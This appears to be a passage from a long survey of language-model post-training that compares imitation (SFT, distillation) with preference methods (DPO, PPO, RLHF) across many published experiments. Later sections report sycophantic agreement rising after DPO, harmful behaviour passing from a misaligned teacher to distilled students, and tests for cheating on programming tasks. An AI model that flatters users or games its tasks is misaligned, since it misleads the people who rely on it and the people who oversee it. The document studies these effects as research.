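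These win rates depend on the test conditions. Human judges gave the PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT (55.1% against 52.9%), but the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. On a related test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%. The crowdworkers liked longer answers, and both PPO and best-of-*n* selection more than doubled the average answer length, so style may account for some of the gain.

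### What if GPT-4 writes the answers?

Developers of open models soon replaced people with language models in both stages. A common recipe began with SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations with answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers for the preference step. Models improved a great deal in the second step, but that step introduced both a new training method and feedback from a stronger model.

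Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated the two by also having GPT-4 write answers to the same prompts. They used single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, about 46,000 in all, and several base models, including Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek. Each base model went through three kinds of training:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
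- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

An ideal comparison would use every prompt for one method or the other, but preference training works poorly on a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so some prompts went to SFT first. When the researchers increased the number of SFT examples for Llama 7B, its performance rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and 10% of the prompts gave nearly the same result as all of them. The split was therefore uneven, with a small SFT stage and most of the prompts left for feedback.

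GPT-4 also judged the finished models, using the same wording as when it labelled the training pairs. This should have favoured the models trained on its feedback, because their training objective was almost the same as the test. Each training pair included an answer from the teacher because this worked better than using two answers from the student.

Adding GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers improved every base model except Llama 7B, often by more than ten percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that result on every base model. The same happened when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher and judge. When Sharma and colleagues also used GPT-4's answers in the small SFT stage, adding its feedback improved little or not at all on SFT with its answers alone. They infer that AI feedback helps mainly when the model giving it is stronger than the one that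 wrote the demonstrations.

They also tried PPO on Mistral 7B. It gained at most 3.4 points over its SFT starting point, compared with 14.4 for DPO, and still scored far below the model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. They attribute PPO's weak results partly to their limited computing budget, so these results aren't good evidence against PPO in general.

Their preference step had other disadvantages. For each prompt, the copying student learned from a whole GPT-4 answer, up to several hundred tokens long, while the feedback student learned only from GPT-4's choice between two weaker answers. DPO also learned from a fixed set of pairs, whereas Swamy and colleagues got better results by ranking new answers. The comparison is a fair guide to what a developer should ask GPT-4 for, but it is less reliable for judging what a preference step can achieve.

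### Why copying can beat feedback

A toy problem in Sharma and colleagues' paper shows how this can happen. It has 100 possible answers, ranked by true quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One version of the student copies 500,000 of the teacher's answers. The other learns from 500,000 pairs of its own answers, labeled by a judge who knows their true quality. The researchers fit a reward model to those labels and calculate the best possible distribution under the RLHF objective, with β set to 0.1. The copying student's answers vary more but are better on average.

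The student trained on feedback improves on its starting point, but its training pairs contain hardly any excellent answers for the judge to reward. In principle, training with the true reward could still make a rare but excellent answer more likely than a common mediocre one, because with β at 0.1 a reward lead of 1.4 multiplies an answer's odds by about 1.2 million. However, the learned reward is unreliable for answers that almost never appeared in its training pairs, and lowering β makes the result depend more on those unreliable estimates.

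The outcome could be different if the student sometimes writes better answers than its teacher usually does, because training on feedback could reinforce those answers, while copying would keep reproducing the teacher's usual ones. The result also depends on whether the test uses an average score or a win rate. One terrible answer can pull down an average score, but it counts as only one loss in a win rate, so the copying student's occasional bad answers hurt its win rate less.

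The base model may also limit performance. When Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preferences between Llama 7B's answers, it reached a win rate of 68.5%, close to the 71.1% it reached using its own answers. Llama 7B reached 47.6% using Mistral's answers and 45.0% using its own. Better answer pairs only slightly improved the weaker base model, so poor exploration, as in the toy problem, cannot be the whole explanation.

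### Why the result may not extend to human feedback

Sharma and colleagues advise against concluding that SFT is also enough when people supply the data. Contractors who must write thousands of detailed answers may lack the knowledge or incentive to do it well, though they can still recognise a good answer. For a language model, by contrast, comparing two answers can be more expensive than writing one, because the model has to read both.

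Dubois and colleagues provide some evidence that the source of the preferences matters. When people judged the results, PPO with human preferences won 55% of comparisons against Davinci003, and PPO with GPT-4's preferences won 50%. The SFT model they both started from won 44%. A third version learned from the simulated judges after the researchers reversed a quarter of their choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. It won only 43%, so preference training can fail to improve on the SFT model if the preferences are noisy enough.

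Copying also requires a strong teacher to exist already, and a company training the strongest model available has no better assistant to copy. OpenAI had trained the teacher, GPT-4, with RLHF, so its answers already reflected human preferences. Sharma and colleagues' result therefore supports copying as a way to inherit the benefits of RLHF, but it doesn't show that the teacher's RLHF was unnecessary.

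### Does the result hold on newer models?

A preference step may still help a model that has already copied strong answers, even when the judge is no stronger than the teacher. The SFT data for Tülu 3 8B, an open assistant built on a Llama 3 base model, already included answers by people and by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. For the preference step, its developers collected strong models' answers to 271,000 prompts, had GPT-4o score them, and trained with DPO. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.0. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares its answers with those of a reference model, rose from 12.2% to 32.8%.

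Some of that gain might still have come from the strong models that wrote the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same SFT model and prompts but used answers from two small models. Without using a judge, they treated every answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and every answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected. The SFT model's average rose to 63.4 and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 36.1%, slightly above the results of the original recipe. Pairs from two small Llama models raised its average to 61.1, although the better of the two averaged only 55.5, so a stronger teacher or judge can't explain these gains.

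Geng and colleagues also compared this DPO training with further SFT, which improved the model only when the answers came from a stronger model. The gain grew with that model's strength, but even SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 helped less than DPO on the pairs from the two small models. As they point out, the starting model had already been trained to copy very strong answers, so further SFT may have had little to add. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, who studied what to do first with a base model, they tested what to do after a great deal of copying.

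A simpler experiment shows that DPO can push a model in the direction of the difference between two answers, far beyond either one. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings moved it towards those examples, to 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it used 81, and made almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

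Training on preferred and rejected answers with DPO can make a model better than its examples, but it can also exaggerate any difference between the answers besides quality. Even a difference in quality doesn't always help. DPO made the student worse when both answers came from much stronger models. In those runs, the preferred answer came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the rejected one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. The probabilities of both answers fell, so the student may have been learning to avoid good answers.

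### Gains by stage in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used the same idea on a larger scale. Its Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, first went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written most of the answers. Further SFT on answers by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but DPO improved it when the developers paired those answers with much poorer ones by Qwen3 0.6B.

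A final stage of RL followed, mostly on mathematics, programming and instructions that a program can check. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, and a language model scored the answers to those. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates after each stage, with Tülu 3 for comparison.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.2% | 32.8% | — |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
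| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% |

The Olmo figures come from a version of the test that corrects for answer length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gains from DPO. Repeated runs typically differ by a little over one point.

RL had a less consistent effect on what judges preferred. When the developers extended the 32-billion-parameter model's RL stage from 750 steps to 2,300, its win rate fell to 69.1%, the same as after SFT, while its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. On-policy training improves what its reward measures, and most of the reward here had little to do with what judges prefer.

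A higher win rate can also come with worse behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after RL. Half of the paper's 250,000 preference pairs came from a strong and a weak Qwen model, and GPT judged the other half. Training on the first half alone produced more sycophancy than training on the second alone. This fits the heading experiment, since nobody had checked what else differed between the strong model's answers and the weak one's.

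Answers to mathematics problems can be checked without relying on a judge's taste. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) trained several small students on a teacher's solutions. Most did better with SFT followed by DPO on correct and incorrect solutions than with SFT on correct solutions alone. DPO without SFT failed for students that initially gave the teacher's correct solutions a low probability. For three students that already gave those solutions a fairly high probability, SFT before DPO changed the score by at most three points. Copying seems to matter most when the student would otherwise rarely write anything like the better answer, as in Sharma and colleagues' toy problem.

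Part of Sharma and colleagues' result has therefore held, since a better teacher makes SFT more effective and a developer who measures a preference step against SFT on weak answers will overrate that step. Their finding that feedback adds little after a model has copied a strong teacher has not held for Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. But the original experiments started each method from a base model with the same budget of prompts, and the newer ones don't, so they don't show that feedback would have beaten training on GPT-4's answers in the original setup.

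### Copying a teacher before and after its preference step

In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying a teacher preserves any of what preference training adds. They were developing a family of small models at Mistral AI and had two internal versions of a larger model, Mistral Medium 3, one trained with SFT only and one that also had preference training. During its own SFT stage, each student learned from one of the two versions by training on text and matching the teacher's probabilities for each token.

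The teacher with preference training was always substantially better, and its students kept their advantage even after their own preference step. Copying therefore passed on some of what the teacher gained from its preference step, which contradicts the strongest reading of Schulman's claim. But a student that matches a teacher's probabilities gets more information than an outsider gets from ChatGPT's text, so copying text alone might pass on less.

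The students still benefited from their own preference step. For each prompt, the student wrote two answers, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the student on the ranked pair. Liu and colleagues found that this significantly improved agreement with human preferences over both SFT and DPO on stored pairs. After copying, the students still sometimes repeated themselves endlessly, and the developers used the preference step to correct this by automatically marking any such answer as the loser.

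## How much comes from the base model and how much from the preference step?

Mistral AI's students gained from copying a preference-trained teacher, but earlier students trained on ChatGPT's answers gained less. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that these open models picked up ChatGPT's style but hardly any of its knowledge. The students lacked both ChatGPT's base model and its RLHF. Either difference could explain the gap, so the result doesn't clearly support Schulman.

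### Copying ChatGPT into smaller models

The student models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Most of the training data came from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online, including about 50,000 from ShareGPT. The researchers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning and varied the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The style was also close. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did the same 13% of the time, and the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time.

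When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best student model structured its answer as ChatGPT did, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. The crowdworkers' test left out programming prompts because the crowdworkers couldn't review those reliably, but they could miss errors in other answers too.

The difference showed up on benchmarks. The published version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), gives scores for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and for news summaries. "Broad" training used the general conversations, and "targeted" training used ChatGPT's answers to tasks like those in the test.

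| Model | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Broad copying made both students worse at recalling facts and better at summarising. That fits Goldberg's distinction, since a summary's content is all in the prompt. But format may also explain some of the pattern. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a chatty answer can be marked wrong even if it contains the right name, and the 6,000 targeted examples taught a terse style along with any facts.

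Collecting more conversations didn't close the gap. As the data grew, the crowdworkers' ratings levelled off, and scores for factual knowledge, exam questions and programming stayed flat or fell. A larger base model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores. In the table, the 13-billion-parameter student beats the smaller one by five points on Natural Questions after the same broad training. (The smallest student was GPT-2, an older model with different pre-training data, so the full comparison covers more than size. Gudibande and colleagues treat size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model.)

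### Was RLHF the missing ingredient?

Gudibande and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of RLHF. That would require either an RLHF-trained LLaMA to compare with the copies or a copy trained from ChatGPT's own base model, and they had neither. They point out that a developer could also use ChatGPT's judgements for a preference step, which they did not try.

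ChatGPT's lead on factual questions more likely comes from pre-training than from the preference step. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" attributes the lead to ChatGPT having absorbed far more from the web than LLaMA had, and notes that the copied answers amounted to about a thousandth of the pre-training data. It also concludes that if two groups had equally good base models, one could easily copy the other model's persona and behaviour. This conclusion favours copying, but the paper didn't test it, because all the models it trained to imitate ChatGPT were weaker than ChatGPT. The paper's first abstract called imitation a false promise outright, while the softer 2024 abstract says it is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic language.

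The paper is good evidence that copying can't make up for a weak base model and that crowdworkers may not notice the remaining weakness, but it is poor evidence about what RLHF adds.

### Putting a small model's training on a large base

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to vary the two ingredients separately. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, measures how fine-tuning changed a small model's log-probabilities and adds that change to a large base model's:

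$$\log \tilde\pi(y_t) = \log \pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y_t) + \Big[\log \pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y_t) - \log \pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y_t)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

Every term depends on the prompt and the answer so far, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The three models run together to produce one answer, with no further training.

The exact solution for RLHF justifies this. Rearranging it lets us treat any fine-tuned model as the optimum for some reward, namely the model's log-probability minus its base model's. The bracketed term is that implied reward, so it also exists for models trained only with SFT.

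In a made-up example, the small base model is asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and it tends to give the year. Its fine-tuned version has learned to answer with a place, but is about as likely to say Beijing as Paris, which is correct.

| Next token | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ base | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
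| Beijing | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The large base model has learned the fact but would usually answer the wrong question. The small model's fine-tuning corrects that, and the combination answers "Paris" 88% of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues combined one model's fine-tuning with another's base model, pairing models of about 7 billion parameters with much larger ones in the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. GPT-4 scored the answers to everyday requests and to harder factual questions. Applying the small model's fine-tuning to the large base model achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality between the small and large fine-tuned models. Applying the large model's fine-tuning to the small base model mostly improved helpfulness. Knowledge therefore came largely from pre-training, while helpfulness benefited more from fine-tuning at a larger scale.

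As a fact-checker, GPT-4 agreed with human raters only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. But when the researchers examined 30 disagreements closely, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

One of the small models was Vicuna, a LLaMA trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, much like Gudibande and colleagues' student models. Applying Vicuna's fine-tuning to a larger LLaMA base made it more factual without any more answers from ChatGPT, which supports Gudibande and colleagues' diagnosis.

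These results don't isolate the effect of the preference step. Vicuna and the Falcon assistants had only SFT. Only the Llama 2 assistants also had RLHF, and for them the bracket measures both stages together. The same arithmetic would isolate the preference step if it subtracted the log-probabilities of an SFT model instead of those of a base model.

### Is post-training only style?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few good examples might be enough for all the training after pre-training.

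"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference step. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform style. On 300 test prompts, people rated the resulting model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than those of Davinci003, which was trained with RLHF, in 65%.

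The first figure means that GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time, so LIMA was clearly worse. The second has the same flaw as the ChatGPT experiment, except that here it makes cloning look better. LIMA and Davinci003 have different base models, and LIMA's, LLaMA, may have been the better one. When Dubois and colleagues kept the base model fixed, PPO did 11 points better than SFT against Davinci003.

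The paper's comparison of LIMA with Alpaca 65B is fairer because both started from the same base model. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 answers copied from Davinci003, an RLHF-trained model, and LIMA on a thousand carefully chosen human answers. LIMA usually did better, so a teacher's RLHF doesn't make up for mediocre prompts and answers.

LIMA's small training set also left it unreliable on harmful requests. After training on 13 examples of refusing such requests, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent.

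### How far can a base model get with a prompt?

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant with its base model token by token. The assistant answered 1,000 requests. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same text so far and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot".

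The share was similar for Vicuna, which was trained from the same base to copy ChatGPT, so by this measure both RLHF and cloning left most token choices unchanged. But the measure is a poor guide to how much the remaining choices matter. The base model predicts each token from the assistant's preceding text, so its earlier mismatches don't carry forward. If each position were independent, the chance of ten first choices in a row matching would be $0.777^{10}$, or 8%. In fact, the two models differ most near the start of an answer, where a single token, such as "cannot" or "Here", can decide whether the user gets help.

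Lin and colleagues then tested the base models without further training, putting instructions and three example answers in the prompt. On the researchers' own test set, the prompted models matched or beat the official assistants built on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

The result did not hold up well when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, applied the same prompt to more models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores both turns of a short conversation. They had access to GPT-4's base model, which few outsiders have.

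| Base model | First turn, prompted | First turn, assistant | Second turn, prompted | Second turn, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Only the two models in the original study scored higher on the first turn with prompting than with post-training. For GPT-4, post-training added one point on the first turn and four on the second. Part of the second-turn gap exists because the prompt contained only single-turn examples. Two-turn examples raised the second-turn score of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below its official assistant version.

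Some of what looks like alignment comes from how tokens are chosen. An unprompted Mistral base model scored about 6.6 on the first turn when it always chose the most likely token, with a penalty on repetition, compared with 7.0 with the three examples and 8.06 for the assistant. Random sampling hurts a base model because it sometimes picks a poor, unlikely token. Fine-tuning removed most of this sensitivity to sampling.

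The model also learned more than style from the examples. When Zhao and colleagues kept six good answers in the prompt but paired each with the wrong question, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13.

### Measuring how much post-training adds

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that reasoning improved significantly with more fine-tuning examples, and called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changed only a model's final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. This reproduced an assistant's safety behaviour, but not its results on school mathematics or TruthfulQA.

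Much of the dispute turned on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity. Given a model with parameters θ, the complexity of reaching a score δ on a task *T* is the length of the shortest program that gets there using that model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P, \theta) \ge \delta\}$$

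The program can hold a prompt, some compressed training data or a set of weight changes, whichever is shortest. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

The untuned base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. This partly reconciles the two camps, because a little information produces most of the improvement, though the last few points may take a great deal more.

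The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model reached at most 67.6% on GSM8K, while the same network with random parameters reached 1.1%, so pre-training made the ability available. But the base model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference. Post-training also raised the best score, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a smaller model.

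Both models were trained on GSM8K-style data during post-training, which could explain part of this result. "Post-training" here again refers to all the stages together. The result is somewhat encouraging for imitation, because a good enough base model may have little to learn from the teacher on any one task, but an assistant has to handle a very large number of tasks.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

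Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated SFT from the preference step and followed models through both. They took prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset, rephrased them as questions where necessary, and selected 550 on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

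SFT moved opinions quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations largely with GPT-3.5, raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca's examples raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was built to teach opinions, but the shifts were in line with their content, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

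The preference step then used two popular sets of comparisons and three algorithms: PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Bhatia and colleagues describe the further change as minimal. That is fair for many of their figures, but not for those on climate change, where support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. The SimPO increase is about 70% of the headline shift from SFT, though that shift was on a different topic.

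They say the changes are generally smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly express the same opinions and differ in length, tone or wording. A model can't learn to prefer one opinion over another from pairs that express the same opinion.

To test this, the researchers had a Qwen model write two opposed answers to each of 9,453 prompts, and trained on these instead. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, more than any of the SFT shifts reported above, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because SFT had left opposing answers with a low probability.

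PPO barely changed the model's opinions in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. PPO is the algorithm closest to the RLHF that Schulman had in mind, so at least for opinions, the standard method mostly preserved what the model had learned from cloning. A developer could get a different result by changing the preference pairs, the penalty or the algorithm.

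### Giving credit to the stages of newer models

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, reports a similar result for commercial models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pre-trained Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions. The SFT-only and released versions behaved very similarly in tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals, harmful answers and cheating on a programming task. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn against assuming the result holds for other companies' models.

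Readers of Google DeepMind's post raised good objections. One suggested that Google's safety RL may be weak, in which case the finding is more about Gemini than about RL. Another asked how the models behaved before SFT, since pre-training might explain part of the result. A third asked whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model that had been given special instructions. This matters a lot here because answers from an RLHF-trained assistant would already reflect human preferences.

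SFT's influence also isn't easy to control. Google DeepMind's follow-up paper, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

Open models with published checkpoints allow the same accounting for other behaviour, and the credit goes to different stages:

- *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) counted how often OLMo 2 7B failed to recall something from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RL.
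- *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many plausible continuations a model has at each step of writing a story. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT cut this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version the order reversed, with 14.9% for SFT and 25.6% for DPO.
- The increase in sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B, described earlier, came at the DPO stage.

All these figures are biased in favour of SFT because it comes first. If either stage could teach a model to stay on topic, the model will already have learned it from SFT, so a small change during DPO doesn't show that a preference step would be useless on its own. A later stage also builds on the effects of the earlier one, as DPO did with opposition to immigration.

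*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses part of this question by training models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or RL, and SFT followed by both in either order. The earlier stages usually use balanced data so that the model reaches the last stage without a strong preference, which separates the effect of DPO from that of RL. Every path still begins with SFT, because the model has to learn the answer format before anyone can score or reward its choices.

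## Do an RLHF-trained model's habits and values pass to a copy?

Developers who keep every checkpoint can see what each stage of training changed, but people who have only the finished model can easily blame the wrong stage. In 2022, researchers spent months attributing the odd habits of OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 to RLHF, which OpenAI had not used to train it.

### A habit blamed on RLHF

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous researcher janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" The model gave almost the same reply every time, saying that the question has no one answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The original GPT-3 base model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

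janus also edited the reply about bugs partway through and let the model carry on. The model accommodated most small changes and then returned to nearly the same ending, that people must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. More random sampling didn't bring back the variety. The model kept to its stock reply until the randomness was high enough to produce gibberish.

Researchers call this mode collapse, which means a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. RLHF seemed a likely cause because maximising a reward favours the single best answer. janus later recalled discussing the model's habits "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom pointed out that this attribution was mistaken.

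OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, its form of SFT on human-written and top-rated model answers. It had trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Both reportedly started from the same base model, which allowed a rough comparison of the two methods.

Researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, ran that comparison. The strong preference for 97 appeared in the FeedME model but not in the RLHF model. On another prompt, the base model had the most concentrated probabilities of the three, and the remaining prompts showed no consistent order. In another of janus's examples, a story's narrator kept walking out almost as soon as the story began. The old base model davinci did much the same in six of ten attempts, so post-training may not have caused that habit. The researchers concluded that they knew of no strong reason for RLHF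 to cause more mode collapse than fine-tuning.

The writer gwern disagreed, after generating a lot of poetry with both models. The FeedME model could change topic and form on request, while the RLHF model kept producing sentimental verse, often rhyming even after gwern told it not to. gwern suspected that the researchers had measured the wrong thing. A model can have many possible next words and still end every story the same way, as one RL-trained model did with a wedding party. One of the researchers replied that they had tried to compare whole answers by meaning, but similar answers had come out far apart on their measure.

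It is also unclear where the FeedME model got its habits. Jan Leike said that the copied samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. OpenAI did not say how it had trained those models. If some had gone through RLHF, SFT may have copied a habit that RLHF produced. The Conjecture researchers thought this unlikely because text-davinci-003 lacked the preference for 97. But text-davinci-003 came later, so it is weak evidence about the earlier models that wrote the samples. Even if none of those models had gone through RLHF, keeping only top-rated answers would have favoured whatever style the raters liked.

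### Where does the variety go?

Open checkpoints allow a better test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, on 15 tasks from summarising to writing stories, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

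| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only, from the base model | — | — | — | 93% |

Copying removed nearly all the variety that the Think model lost. The answers it copied during SFT came mainly from two teachers, while the Instruct model's came from a wider range of sources. The Instruct model had also started from the Think model after SFT, so its second round of copying restored some of the variety that the first had removed. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data influences when a model loses variety, which could explain why researchers had blamed different training methods for the loss.

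Most of the models in the last row learned from rewards that a program could check, so their results don't show that RLHF would preserve variety. The models in that row also wrote stories little better than the base model's, winning about half of the comparisons, whereas the Think and Instruct models won more than 97%.

The results support gwern's complaint about measurement. After all three stages, the Think model's stories scored 0.80 for variety of wording, compared with 0.23 for the base model's, but their diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who looked only at the wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

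This experiment has the same gap as the FeedME episode, because one of the two main teachers, DeepSeek R1, had been trained with RL. The Think model may have copied narrowness that R1 had acquired through RL, or it may have become narrow because so many of its examples came from so few sources.

### Copying a teacher with a known fault

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a teacher a trait that the student lacks. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using three released assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each one on harmful answers to a single kind of request, such as medical advice or financial tutoring. The resulting teachers also gave harmful answers to other kinds of request, an effect called emergent misalignment.

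The student was the original assistant, without the harmful training. It learned from the teacher on 240 harmless prompts about other things, in one of three ways:

- SFT trained it on the teacher's written answers.
- Full-probability distillation used the same answers, but the student matched the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.

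For the first two methods, another model had removed any teacher answer that looked misaligned. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own answers and never on text the teacher wrote. This method minimises the reverse KL, using the teacher's probabilities where RLHF uses a reward. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gave it 0.05, that token adds log(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, to the loss, and training tends to make it less likely.

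The table gives the share of answers that were coherent but harmful or untruthful, averaged over all the teachers.

| | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.8% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Student, SFT | 27.1% | 29.8% | 26.3% |
| Student, full probabilities | 39.7% | 39.9% | 36.0% |
| Student, on-policy | 38.9% | 41.2% | 36.5% |

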